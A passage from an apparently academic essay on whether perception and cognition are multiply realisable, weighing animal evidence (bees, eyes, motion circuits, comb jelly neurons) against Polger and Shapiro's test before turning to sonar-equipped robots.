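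A bee could match colours by learning two separate rules, "after blue, choose blue" and "after yellow, choose yellow". The researchers therefore replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal stripes, to which neither rule applied. The bees still chose the matching pattern about as often as they had matched the colours. Bees trained with scents also transferred what they had learned to colours. Another group learned to choose the arm that did not match the sample and transferred that too, so the results do not just reflect a natural preference for whatever a bee has recently seen.

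However, the bees may have used familiarity. Many neurons respond less strongly to a repeated stimulus. After a bee has seen vertical stripes, a second set of vertical stripes would produce a weaker response than horizontal ones, and the bee could learn to approach whatever produced the weaker response. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a computer model of the bee's brain that worked this way. It learned the task, transferred the rule to new stimuli and did about as well as real bees.

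A comparison with pigeons also suggests that the bees' task might have an easy solution. In 2006 Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright trained pigeons to judge whether two pictures were the same. After training with eight pictures, the pigeons were right about new ones roughly 51 per cent of the time, which is almost chance, and after training with 1,024 they were right about 85 per cent of the time. The bees generalised after training with only two colours. The tasks differ, since the pigeons compared pictures side by side, but it would be surprising if bees found the general idea of sameness so much easier to learn.

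However, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2005 that bees which passed two patterns in a tunnel could learn which of them to match. Both patterns were familiar, so familiarity alone would not have been enough to choose between them. The bees could have relied on how much the familiarity of each pattern had faded, but then they would also have been keeping track of time or order.

Honeybees can be trained to choose patterns in which one shape is above or below another, but they can sometimes do this without learning the relation. When Marie-Geneviève Guiraud, Mark Roper and Lars Chittka filmed bees in such a task in 2018, they found that the bees usually inspected the lower shape first and could use that shape alone to choose.

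Even if familiarity explains the sameness experiment, the bees did detect whether the new pattern matched the old one. At a coarse grain, this is the same ability that a person uses in the maze, but at a fine grain it may be quite different, because a person can also notice that two things are alike when seeing both for the first time at the same time. Showing bees two unfamiliar patterns at once would help to test whether they can do this too.

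### A few traits in three lineages

Coombs and Trestman (2024), in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, offer an explanation of why complex brains evolved in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods but not elsewhere. They recorded whether 35 traits of the body, senses, brain, movement and behaviour are present in 17 lineages, including these three. Six traits stood out:

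- flexible limbs
- sharp eyes
- eyes that can move
- layered visual regions in the brain
- senses that detect rotation in three dimensions
- fast movement

All six help animals to guide their movements by sight. An animal that moves fast with sharp eyes would see a blur unless it could detect its own rotation and move its eyes to compensate. Sharp eyes also produce far more information. Coombs and Trestman cite an estimate that sharp eyes need about a thousand times as much processing as eyes with poor resolution, and they think layered visual regions evolved to handle the load. Once an animal can predict how a scene will change as it moves, it has part of what it needs to plan.

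One active group of segmented worms has some of these traits but not all, and fossils suggest that the ancestors of segmented worms had more complex nervous systems than some of their descendants. Jellyfish and starfish each belong to a lineage with only one of the nine most advanced traits, and neither lineage has a complex brain. So a single trait doesn't seem to be enough for a complex brain.

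If a trait arose in three of the 17 lineages at random, the chance that it would be these three is 1 in 680. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests. The traits are not independent, since a layered visual region is of little use without a good eye. Coombs and Trestman also began by treating these three lineages as having complex brains, partly because their brains have many distinct regions, and then counted a feature of the brain among the traits that explain the complexity. They acknowledge that the lineages largely share the genes that control the development of limbs, eyes and brains, so these may not be three fully independent trials.

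Several critics asked why vision should matter more than echolocation. Coombs and Trestman (2025), replying in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, leave open whether vision requires more computation. They point out that good eyes appeared in the Cambrian, hundreds of millions of years before bats and whales evolved sonar in brains already adapted for vision.

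### Whether bodies limit convergence

Barton and Barrett agree that complex brains evolved separately in these three lineages and that complex movement was important. But they reject what they call evolutionary functionalism, the idea that very different brains can carry out the same cognitive process. In their view, similar behaviour evolves repeatedly, but the processes that produce it differ because they are part of how a particular body senses and moves.

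Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which continue to make complex exploratory movements after amputation. The areas of its brain that control movement lack the kind of body map that mammals have. So if an octopus solves a problem that a monkey can also solve, we should not assume that it plans the solution in one place and then sends instructions to its limbs.

Barton and Barrett also use evidence from primates. In one classic test, human babies who have repeatedly found a toy in one place keep reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. Some babies who fail the test pass it if researchers put weights on their arms or stand them up, which suggests that the test doesn't simply measure whether a baby has a stable idea of the object. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and their ability to predict the outcome depended on how far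 their thumbs could oppose their fingers.

These experiments show that an animal's body affects how it does on tests of cognition, but not that two different bodies can never use the same process. For example, weighting a baby's arms might make it easier for the baby to stop a habitual reach without changing what the baby knows about where the toy is.

Barton and Barrett's argument is more convincing for broad abilities such as "intelligence" or "planning", which researchers often define using human examples. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, make a related point about crows, parrots, apes and dolphins. Any two things are similar if we choose the right properties, and the properties we notice may reflect our own way of thinking. A stone that a chimpanzee can use to crack nuts may be too heavy for a raven to lift, so the two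 animals will not learn the same things about stones even if they learn in the same way.

The argument is weaker for narrower abilities that we can define without reference to humans. A fly has six legs and compound eyes, and a mouse has four legs and camera eyes, but both need to know which way they are facing, and both seem to track this by moving a bump of activity around a ring. Barton and Barrett can reply that direction sense belongs to the control of movement, where they expect different species to face common problems. But they also deny a clear line between controlling movement and thinking, so they can't easily dismiss the ring as less than cognition.

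In their reply, Coombs and Trestman accept that bodily traits are part of cognition in any living species, but maintain that adding new traits over evolutionary time made new kinds of cognition possible. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how similar the resulting processes are, and the distribution of traits cannot settle that. Recordings from octopuses would be more informative. An octopus can crawl in any direction without turning its body, so it needs to relate its direction of travel to its heading differently from a fly or a mouse. Finding that it also has a ring that tracks direction would be good evidence that the same process can evolve in very different bodies.

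## Whether the animal cases are multiple realisations

The sense organs and brains of these animals differ in many ways, from the proteins in a lens to the arrangement of cells in a forebrain. The argument's third step requires some of these differences to be relevant, and philosophers of mind have mostly assumed that they are. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, found that fewer than six of the 79 essays in a leading anthology seriously consider views on which multiple realisation is false, and that all of those first appeared more than 40 years ago.

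### Corkscrews

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to explain which differences matter for multiple realisation. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not two realisations of the kind, because colour does nothing to remove a cork. Shapiro said that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations either. The material matters, since a wax corkscrew would bend, but steel and aluminium both contribute stiffness.

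A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one differ in a more important way, because they work by different mechanisms. The waiter's model has one lever that hooks onto the rim of the bottle, and lifting the handle pulls out the cork. The winged model has two toothed arms that grip the shaft of the screw, and pushing them down drives the shaft up. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of whether the neural states behind one mental state in different animals differ like these two corkscrews or like a steel one and an aluminium one.

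### A test with four conditions

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this idea into a test. Two things are multiple realisations of a kind if:

1. One science, or scheme of classification, puts them in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make them different under the second scheme are among those that make them the same under the first.
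4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind.

Polger and Shapiro explain the conditions using watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). Their slogan is that multiple realisations must be "differently the same". Digital and mechanical watches are both watches, but a jeweller would repair them differently. A mechanical watch keeps time by counting the swings of a small wheel, and a digital one by counting the vibrations of a crystal. An hourglass fails the first condition because it is not enough like a watch. Two mechanical watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length fail the fourth.

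The fourth condition also excludes some differences that do affect the job. Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, describes Shapiro's example of two watches whose springs differ slightly in length, so that one runs fast and the other slow. The difference in length explains only the difference in timekeeping, and the two watches work in the same way.

A lot depends on how strictly we read the first condition. Baysan's *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book* begins by asking whether fish swim. If swimming is exactly what people do in water, fish don't swim. For minds, Polger and Shapiro leave the classification to the sciences, using psychology to judge what is the same and neuroscience to judge what is different. The philosopher Mark Couch objects that scientists in one field often disagree about how to classify things. Polger and Shapiro reply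 that scientific classifications are only evidence about which kinds exist, and can be wrong.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

In newborn ferrets, the nerve fibres from the eyes are still growing towards their targets. Researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected these fibres so that signals from the eyes reached the cortex that normally handles sound. The grown ferrets responded to light as something they saw rather than heard. This looks like a very good case of multiple realisation, with one kind of perception in two kinds of cortex.

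Polger and Shapiro say the rewired ferrets fail the first condition because they saw less well than normal ferrets and had more trouble telling patterns apart. Mallatt and Feinberg, who accept many other cases, agree about this one. But the requirement seems too strict, since someone with cataracts also sees less well than other people and we still call it seeing.

A better objection falls under the second condition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the rewired auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The visual input seems to have caused much the same mechanism to develop in a new place. Shapiro argued in 2008 that the remaining differences explained only why the ferrets saw worse, like the spring in the slow watch.

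Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, objects that the test would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps a function after its parts change, an ability she considers one of the most interesting things about living systems. She may be right, but an animal that rebuilds the usual mechanism elsewhere gives no evidence that a different mechanism could perform the same function.

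There is a similar dispute about owl monkeys. When researchers cut the nerve that carries touch from the palm side of a monkey's thumb and index finger, the patch of cortex that had served that skin began to respond to the backs of the same fingers. Polger and Shapiro say the patch changed its function. Mallatt and Feinberg say touch on the backs of the fingers is the same function as before and now has an additional realiser. They are right that the function is the same, but the new patch is the same sort of cortex as its neighbour and seems to do the same thing, so the monkey has gained more of the same realiser.

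### Compensating differences

Kenneth Aizawa (2013) argued that multiple realisation is common wherever several properties jointly produce a result, because a change in one can make up for a change in another. The resistance of a wire is:

*R* = *ρl* / *A*

Here *ρ* is the resistivity of the metal, *l* the wire's length and *A* the area of its cross-section. Three quite different wires can have the same resistance:

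| Wire | Resistivity (ohm metres) | Length | Area | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 m | 1 mm² | 0.017 ohms |
| Copper, longer and thicker | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 m | 2 mm² | 0.017 ohms |
| Aluminium, thicker | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 m | 1.65 mm² | 0.017 ohms |

The three wires have resistances that are equal to as many decimal places as we like, which answers the complaint that different realisers never produce exactly the same thing. Polger and Shapiro reply that all three wires resist current in the same way and differ only in amounts.

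Mallatt and Feinberg think large enough differences in amount become differences in kind. Force is mass times acceleration, so a slow earthmover and a bullet can exert the same force, but engineers would design them very differently. The designs would differ, but the differences concern how to move a heavy or a light object. Once the object is moving, mass and acceleration combine in the same way in both cases.

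Their example from animals is better. Squid and fish both escape from danger by means of very fast nerve fibres. The speed of a signal along a fibre is proportional to:

(1/*C*) × √(*d* / 4*R*ₘ*R*ᵢ)

where *d* is the fibre's diameter, *C* and *R*ₘ are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and *R*ᵢ is the resistance of the fluid inside. A squid's giant fibre is 1 to 1.5 mm wide, and the fish's is only 0.04 to 0.09 mm. If one fibre is 20 times as wide as another and they are otherwise alike, its signals travel √20, or about 4.5, times as fast. The fish makes up for its narrow fibres with myelin, a fatty wrapping that lowers *C* and raises *R*ₘ. Wrapping a fibre in *n* layers of membrane would divide *C* by *n* and multiply *R*ₘ by *n*, so the speed would rise by √*n*, and about 20 layers would close the gap.

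Widening a fibre and wrapping it are different ways to speed up its signals, so this case passes the test if the kind is "fast signalling". But escape signalling is not a mental state, as Mallatt and Feinberg acknowledge.

Weiskopf also describes a case at the level of neural circuits. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a network of three nerve cells that controls part of a lobster's digestion. They varied the strengths of its connections and other properties, and more than 450,000 versions produced the right rhythm. So a nervous system can tolerate wide variation in its parts. But the versions mostly differ in how strongly the same few cells affect one another, so they don't necessarily count as 450,000 different mechanisms.

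### The grain objection

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisation often seems to occur only because philosophers describe minds in broad terms and brains in detail. We call what a person and an octopus feel "pain", ignoring any differences, but then list every difference between their neurons. If we described minds and brains in similar detail, they thought, the mental kinds and the brain kinds would correspond.

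Motion detection in flies and mice shows what they mean. Described coarsely, both animals detect the direction of motion by delaying one signal and comparing it with another. Described finely, they use different cells, but they also respond to different ranges of speed. The two animals therefore seem to be alike in both function and mechanism or different in both, depending on how finely they are described.

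Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would make little sense if each species saw in its own way. Shapiro replied that monkey and human brains share an inheritance, so we would expect them to work alike. The test cases should be brains that are not closely related but still produce similar vision.

Weiskopf accepts that mixing grains can be a cheat but thinks it is sometimes justified. To explain why two unrelated animals share an ability, we need a description of the ability coarse enough to cover both, and we may then find that each animal has a different mechanism for it. Biologists do this whenever they identify what a group of cells does and then list circuits that could do it. A coarsely described ability can also have several coarsely described mechanisms. Clocks, for example, can keep time with wheels or crystals.

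The grain objection also applies to finer descriptions, which can reveal similarities between species. The standard example of multiple realisation is that humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with mushroom bodies. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Altering a single protein in this chain can make an animal learn normally and then forget. Flies also have mushroom bodies, so the bee's organ and ours may work in the same way inside their cells. Aizawa replied that the proteins in the chain vary between species too, but some of that variation may not affect how the chain works, just as a corkscrew can work the same way in different metals.

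### Kim's dilemma

Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that multiple realisation, where it occurs, undermines the claim that a mental kind is a single scientific kind. Sciences group things by what they can cause. On Kim's view, a particular pain can cause exactly what its realiser can cause. So if human and octopus pains have realisers with different causal powers, the pains have different powers too, and they don't belong in one scientific kind.

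Kim's example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece we had tested was jadeite, our results would tell us nothing about nephrite, because the two minerals share little more than a name. *Emergence Unscathed* (McClamrock, 1993) quotes and disputes Kim's conclusion that multiply realised mental kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". Kim thought that psychology could still reduce human pain to one thing and octopus pain to another.

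Shapiro's version of the dilemma concerns mechanisms. If two corkscrews share the properties that let them remove corks, they are not different realisations. If they share few of those properties, few laws will apply to both, and those will be "numbingly dull", such as that mousetraps catch mice, or that camera eyes and compound eyes are both for seeing.

Temperature is a problem for Kim's argument because it is multiply realised and still has interesting laws. In a gas it is the average energy of the moving molecules, in a solid the molecules can only vibrate, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules. Yet in all these cases heat flows from the hotter thing to the colder one.

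A law about perception can also hold across different mechanisms. An animal that works out an object's size from its distance and the angle it fills will misjudge the size if it misjudges the distance, whether it got the distance by comparing the views from two eyes or by timing an echo. That follows from geometry, but whether an animal combines angle and distance at all is an empirical question. Sighted people do, and blind people who echolocate seem to, but the bats that Heinrich and Wiegrebe tested did not. Classifying animals by whether they perceive size as constant therefore groups them differently from classifying them by sense organ, and it helps predict their mistakes.

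Not every functional kind is as useful as this. The philosopher Colin Klein gives the example of brittleness. Most of what engineers discover about brittle steel does not apply to brittle glass. "Intelligence" may be more like brittleness than like temperature. We have to check, for each kind, whether anything we learn from one realiser applies to the others.

### Couch and Weiskopf on eyes

Couch argued in 2004 that defenders of multiple realisation must show both that the physical mechanisms differ and that the functions are identical. The eyes of octopuses and primates clearly differ physically, with different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. These differences also make them respond to different light and at different speeds, so Couch holds that their functions are similar but not identical. In *Functional Properties and Convergence in Biology*, Couch adds that biologists make broad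 claims about convergence when they discuss evolution in general, but are often more cautious in their specialised work.

Couch's standard is very hard to meet when combined with the lesson of the corkscrews. A difference in how a job is done will usually have some effect on the result, as a winged corkscrew takes less strength to use than a waiter's. If any such effect makes the functions different, the only differences left are those with no effect, such as colour, which are irrelevant. A function could then be multiply realised only if the differences balanced exactly, as they do in the wires.

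Weiskopf reads the evidence from eyes the other way, using the horseshoe crab, a relative of spiders with compound eyes. In both its eyes and ours, an active receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours, which is called lateral inhibition. Suppose that each receptor's output is the light it receives minus a fifth of the light that its two neighbours receive together. Along a gradient from dim to bright, we get:

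| Receptor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light received | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The output dips just before the gradient begins and peaks where it ends. People looking at a gradient like this see a thin dark stripe and a thin bright one, called Mach bands, which are not in the light.

The crab's eye performs lateral inhibition through side branches from the cells that carry the signal to the brain. These branches form an apparently random tangle and release histamine. In a mammal's retina, separate horizontal cells form an orderly sheet and influence one another electrically as well as chemically. Weiskopf argues that the two eyes share a functional kind that explains something non-trivial about both. Lateral inhibition is the standard explanation of Mach bands, but that explanation may be wrong, since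 lateral inhibition alone also predicts the bands at sharp edges, where people don't see them. Weiskopf points out that lateral inhibition would still be the same operation in two different mechanisms.

Weiskopf has the stronger argument, though the case is narrower than it looks. The difference between histamine and the mammal's transmitter is rather like the difference between steel and aluminium, because the circuit only needs a chemical that inhibits. One eye uses side branches and the other uses a separate layer of cells, which is more like the difference between two sets of levers. But lateral inhibition is only one step in processing an image, and a simple electronic circuit can also carry it out.

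### The animal cases under the test

The table applies the four conditions to the main cases. It treats three jobs of the eye separately, because the answer differs between them, and also covers how bats and electric fish judge distance.

| Job and animals | Same kind? | Different realisers? | Do the differences bear on how the job is done? | Beyond ordinary variation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
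| Focusing an image: fish and octopus eyes | Yes | In lens proteins | No | No | One realisation |
| Forming an image: camera and compound eyes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiple |
| Turning light into a signal: vertebrate and squid receptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiple |
| Detecting motion: flies and mice | Yes | Yes | In part | Probably | One method, different circuits |
| Avoiding jamming: *Gymnarchus* and *Eigenmannia* | Yes | In place and appearance | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
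| Perceiving and deciding: bird and mammal forebrains | Probably | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| Judging distance: bats and elephantnose fish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Multiple |

Fish and octopus lenses contain different proteins, but a density gradient focuses the light in both. They differ in material but not in how they work, like aluminium and steel versions of the same tool. Camera and compound eyes do work differently. To form an image, an eye must make each receptor respond to light from one direction, which a camera eye does with a single lens and a compound eye does with many.

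Polger and Shapiro have changed their minds about this case. In 2012 they argued that eyes with different light-sensitive chemicals fail the test. At a coarse level of description the eyes do the same thing in the same way, and at a fine level they respond to different colours, which makes them "differently different". By 2016 they accepted camera and compound eyes as a real multiple realisation. The later verdict is more convincing because it depends on how the lenses are arranged, not on the pigments. *The Multiple Realization Book*, a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, questions whether a test that suits corkscrews so well but finds so few multiple realisations in nature is a good test for living things.

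In the motion circuits, the differences in transmitters matter less than they seem to, because each circuit only needs its transmitters to have the right effect at the right moment. A more relevant difference is that the fly uses a whole cell where the mouse uses a single branch of a cell, though the method is much the same in both.

The test doesn't depend on whether flies and mice inherited this method from a common ancestor, because none of the four conditions concerns ancestry. Circuits with a common origin could diverge until they were different realisers, and circuits that evolved separately could work in exactly the same way. Ancestry is relevant to the argument's second step, about independent origins, but only mechanism is relevant to the third.

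Keeley treated the jamming avoidance response as a case of multiple realisation. But the known differences between the two circuits are in location and appearance, which need not affect how the circuits compare timing. To confirm his view, biologists would need to show that the two sets of cells detect a delay of a few microseconds in different ways.

Polger and Shapiro make a similar argument about birds and mammals in *Bird Brains*. They provisionally grant that the two hear in the same way psychologically, but deny that their brains differ in a relevant way. The neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded in the 1960s that the cells that process sound in birds resemble those in the mammalian cortex and connect to one another in nearly the same pattern. If hearing depends on neurons and their connections, it doesn't matter that the cells are arranged in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds.

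Mallatt and Feinberg reply that the shared pattern is only a chain from an input cell to an intermediate cell to an output cell. Even lampreys, jawless fish with tiny brains, have that chain, but they lack the higher abilities of birds and mammals. Birds and mammals differ at the next level of detail. In birds, the intermediate cells send more signals back to the others, and some input cells connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps to select movements.

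This shows that Karten's circuit is not enough to explain higher abilities, but not that the further differences make birds and mammals alike. The direct connection to the striatum might instead give birds an ability that mammals lack, in which case it would fail the third condition. Mallatt and Feinberg say only that the differences "could" make the abilities the same. Polger and Shapiro's side has also lost some support. They cited evidence that the circuits were inherited, but newer studies of developing chicks, mice and geckos suggest that the excitatory circuits evolved separately. As with flies and mice, though, separately evolved circuits may still work in the same way.

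Distance perception is a clearer case than any of these. A bat judges distance by timing an echo, while an elephantnose fish seems to compare the slope of an electric image with its peak. Both use the result to act at the right distance, and in experiments both have learned to tell near objects from far ones. The bat's neurons could not do the fish's job if we gave them the fish's signals, because an electric image has no delay to time. A critic could split distance perception into "echo distance" and "electric distance", but would then have to split human depth perception as well, because we judge depth partly by comparing the images from our two eyes and partly by how things appear to shift as we move.

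Nobody has recorded from individual neurons in an echolocating dolphin, so we can't yet test whether the neural mechanisms of bats and toothed whales are multiple realisations of echolocation.

### Shapiro's constraint thesis

In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), Shapiro argued that convergence counts against multiple realisability. If almost anything could realise a given mental capacity, knowing the capacity would tell us little about the organ behind it, and unrelated lineages would seldom evolve similar organs. But they often do. Shapiro's constraint thesis is that physics, physiology and history leave only a handful of ways to realise a mental capacity, where most philosophers had imagined hundreds or thousands. Similarly, you can get a cork out of a bottle only by pulling, pushing, sucking or twisting it, and oil companies use only two types of bit to drill through rock.

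As a rough model, if *N* mechanisms would do a job equally well and each lineage is equally likely to evolve any of them, the chance that three lineages all evolve the same one is 1/*N*². That is one in four if there are two mechanisms and one in 10,000 if there are 100, so a three-way match is 2,500 times as likely with two mechanisms as with 100.

Wiring is one constraint. If each of 1,000 neurons connected to every other, a brain would need 499,500 connections. If the neurons formed ten groups of 100, with full connections inside each group and one link between each pair of groups, the brain would need 49,545. Connections take up space and energy, so we should expect large brains everywhere to consist of specialised parts, as they do.

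However, the calculation about three lineages assumes that a lineage is equally likely to find every mechanism, which is not the case. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods inherited opsins, neurons and many developmental genes, which would push them towards similar solutions even if thousands of others would work. Natural selection also tends to keep the best design it can reach, even when others would work. Shapiro's argument is therefore strongest where inheritance can't explain the match. For example, fish and octopuses make graded ball lenses from unrelated proteins, yet the lenses have almost the same focal length.

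Convergent evolution in animal senses is difficult to use as evidence for multiple realisability. The more closely two independently evolved mechanisms resemble each other, the more strongly they suggest that the ability tends to evolve, but the less they count as different realisations of it. If the mechanisms are very different, we may doubt that they produce the same ability. For example, an octopus controls its arms largely from within the arms, so it may not be doing what we call planning a reach.

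The way out is to find two mechanisms that do similar things in different ways, which is what the four-part test checks for. Shapiro and Weiskopf both use lateral inhibition as an example. Shapiro takes its recurrence across species as a sign that there are very few ways to process an image. Weiskopf replies that only the operation recurs, and that the constraint on it leaves the physical mechanism fairly free. They hardly disagree about the biology. Shapiro is probably right that an eye that sharpens edges needs something like lateral inhibition, but Weiskopf is right that we can't infer from this which cells will provide it.

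### Constrained multiple realisability

Mallatt and Feinberg take a position between the two, which they call constrained multiple realisability. They accept Shapiro's constraints and expect each mental kind to have only a few realisers, though perhaps more than a handful. But they reject Polger and Shapiro's later step of treating very similar mechanisms as effectively identical. That step turned the constraint thesis into a "modest identity theory", on which some mental kinds are identical to neural kinds and others are multiply realised.

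Mallatt and Feinberg's main case is conscious experience, which they think evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. These animals' brains differ but share many features, including maps of the surroundings, large regions for memory and many levels of processing. However, one of Mallatt and Feinberg's two criteria for consciousness is having mapped sensory pathways in the brain, so it is no surprise that the animals they selected all have maps. Their other criterion, learning complex behaviour from reward and punishment, doesn't have this problem. Memory regions are better evidence of convergence than maps, though an animal that learns so much needs somewhere to store what it learns.

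They also argue that lineages which began with different brains must have reached the same mental state by different routes, and so must realise it differently. This doesn't follow, because different routes can lead to the same result. Fish and octopuses, for example, evolved the same kind of lens from different proteins.

Mallatt and Feinberg suspect that their disagreement with Polger and Shapiro may be "merely semantic", and for most purposes it is. Both sides expect a small number of similar mechanisms, and both allow some real cases of multiple realisation. They differ over how many of the classic cases count, and we can judge each case separately.

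### What the evidence supports at each grain

If we describe the cases only by the job done, the animals clearly share kinds. Several lineages form images, detect the direction of motion and judge distance.

If we describe the method as well, the results are mixed. Fish and octopus lenses use the same method, and so, as far as we know, do the motion circuits of flies and mice. Camera eyes and compound eyes use different methods, as do echolocation and electrolocation to measure distance. So the third step of the argument holds for some of the abilities that make up mind-like perception. It is weakest for the ability as a whole, because biologists have not yet traced how any brain combines located objects with lasting properties into a single scene, let alone compared two brains that do it.

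Animals differ almost everywhere at the level of cells and circuits, but many of these differences matter no more to multiple realisation than a difference in colour between two corkscrews. Philosophers have most often been too quick to claim multiple realisation at this level.

The animals have similar chemistry. They all detect light with opsins, carry signals along membranes by moving charged atoms, and pass many of those signals on with a small set of shared transmitters. Comb jellies may be an exception, since some biologists think they evolved nerve cells independently, with different transmitters. But nobody has shown that a comb jelly perceives objects. The argument's fourth step, that mind-like perception is multiply realisable in living tissue, is therefore plausible if it means the tissue can be organised in different ways. The animal cases provide almost no evidence about what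 happens when the chemistry changes.

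## Whether the conclusion extends from animals to machines

Every animal considered so far is made of living cells, so the fifth step of the argument, that non-living materials can also realise perception and cognition, needs its own evidence. The table lists what these animals have in common and what a machine has instead.

| Shared by all the animals | What varies among them | In a robot controlled by a chip |
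|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells | Number, shape and arrangement | Transistors |
| Ion channels, which let charged atoms through a membrane | Type and timing | Electrons moving through metal and silicon |
| Synapses, where one cell signals to another | Transmitters and their effects | Stored numbers that software multiplies |
| Metabolism | Food and rate | A battery or a mains supply |
| A body that dies if neglected | Size, limbs and habitat | A machine that people can switch off and repair |

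Evolution has varied the architecture of perception but not its material. If bakers had made only wheat loaves, in every possible shape, we would know that bread can have many shapes, but not whether it needs wheat. Similarly, the differences between brains show that the architecture of perception is flexible, but provide almost no evidence about whether the material matters.

Inferring that perception needs neurons would be just as wrong. Mallatt and Feinberg include neurons among the constraints on any conscious system, and all their examples have them. But *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* describes the neurons of bilaterians and of jellyfish and their relatives as almost certainly inherited from a common ancestor. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods are all bilaterians, so they would all have neurons whether or not perception could work without them.

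### Comb jellies and a possible second origin of neurons

Comb jellies, a group of marine predators, may have evolved neurons separately from all other animals, which makes them the hardest biological test of the shared-neuron objection.

Whether the conclusion extends to machines depends partly on the animal family tree. Sponges have no neurons. If they branched off before all other animals, neurons could have evolved once, afterwards. If comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* describes nearly two decades of argument since a genetic study in 2008 put comb jellies first. In 2023 a comparison of how genes are arranged on chromosomes also put comb jellies first, though a critic has since questioned its statistics.

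In November 2025 a paper in *Science* favoured sponges, but its authors asked to withdraw it after other biologists found errors. Thorp (2026) explains in *Retraction of Research Article* that the data contained unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores, and that the software mishandled part of the analysis. Casey Dunn, who worked on the 2008 study and helped find the errors, says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. Even if he is right, sponges might have lost neurons that an earlier ancestor had.

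The cells are unusual. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, reconstructed part of a young comb jelly from electron microscope images. Five neurons in the net beneath its skin shared one continuous membrane, with no synapses between them. The team also injected dye into one cell of a two-cell embryo. The dye later coloured nerve-net cells throughout the animal but other tissues in only half of the body, as we would expect if the nerve-net cells were fused. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe how two injured comb jellies can join and begin to contract in the same rhythm, possibly because their nets fuse.

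Burkhardt and colleagues found that comb jellies do have synapses between the nerve net and the cells that beat the comb rows, despite a remark to the contrary in the Scientific American article. However, *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (Moroz, 2023) reports that comb jellies have relatively few of the genes that other animals use to build synapses, and seem to lack the usual small-molecule neurotransmitters.

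The ion channels of comb jellies (ctenophores) are much more familiar. Bobkov, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores*, recorded from single muscle cells, which are easier to isolate than neurons. The cells had sodium, calcium and potassium channels that open at particular voltages, like those that produce nerve signals in other animals. Bobkov and colleagues conclude that the nerve and muscle cells of comb jellies and other animals descend from one type of electrically excitable cell.

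Shared channels alone don't establish that neurons evolved only once, because the channels are older than animals. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes neurons as living cells assembled from older parts, including voltage-gated channels. *NALCN/Cch1 channelosome subunits originated in early eukaryotes* (Senatore, Mayorova and colleagues, 2025) traces parts of another channel, which helps control how easily neurons fire, back to early organisms with complex cells. Two lineages could therefore have evolved neurons separately from the same inherited parts.

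Comb jellies also provide little evidence about perception. *The 3D architecture of the ctenophore aboral organ* (Ferraioli, Digel and colleagues, 2026) maps their main sense organ in a one-day-old animal. The organ has almost 900 cells of 17 types, including eight weighted cells that rest on four groups of hair-bearing cells, and it detects gravity, light and pressure. Ferraioli and colleagues think it probably evolved independently, because most of the genes that shape similar organs in other animals are missing from comb jellies or active elsewhere in the body. But an animal can tell up from down without perceiving objects. So even if neurons evolved twice, comb jellies show only that a nervous system can be wired very differently while using the same kind of channels.

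### Robots with sonar and an electric sense

Robots provide more direct evidence, because they have none of the living parts that animals share. In 2013 Jan Steckel and Herbert Peremans put a bat-like sonar on a wheeled robot and let it map an office. A robot that measures only its own movements gradually loses its place. If it misjudges distance by 2 per cent, it will be about a metre out after 50 metres. The sonar robot also stored the echo pattern at each place, so when it met a familiar pattern, it could correct its estimate of its position and adjust the map.

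The map was consistent, but the robot never identified the objects that had produced the echoes. The pipistrelles that flew home using echolocation could likewise have done so without perceiving the trees and roads along the way.

In 2018 Itamar Eliakim, Yossi Yovel and colleagues built a robot with one loudspeaker and two microphones, corresponding to a bat's mouth and ears. As it moved through unfamiliar places, it used echoes to mark the edges of obstacles, put them on a single map and find a path between them. A neural network (software made of many simple connected units whose connections change during training) then judged whether each obstacle was a plant. It was right about 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, so the robot was poor at recognising the objects it could locate.

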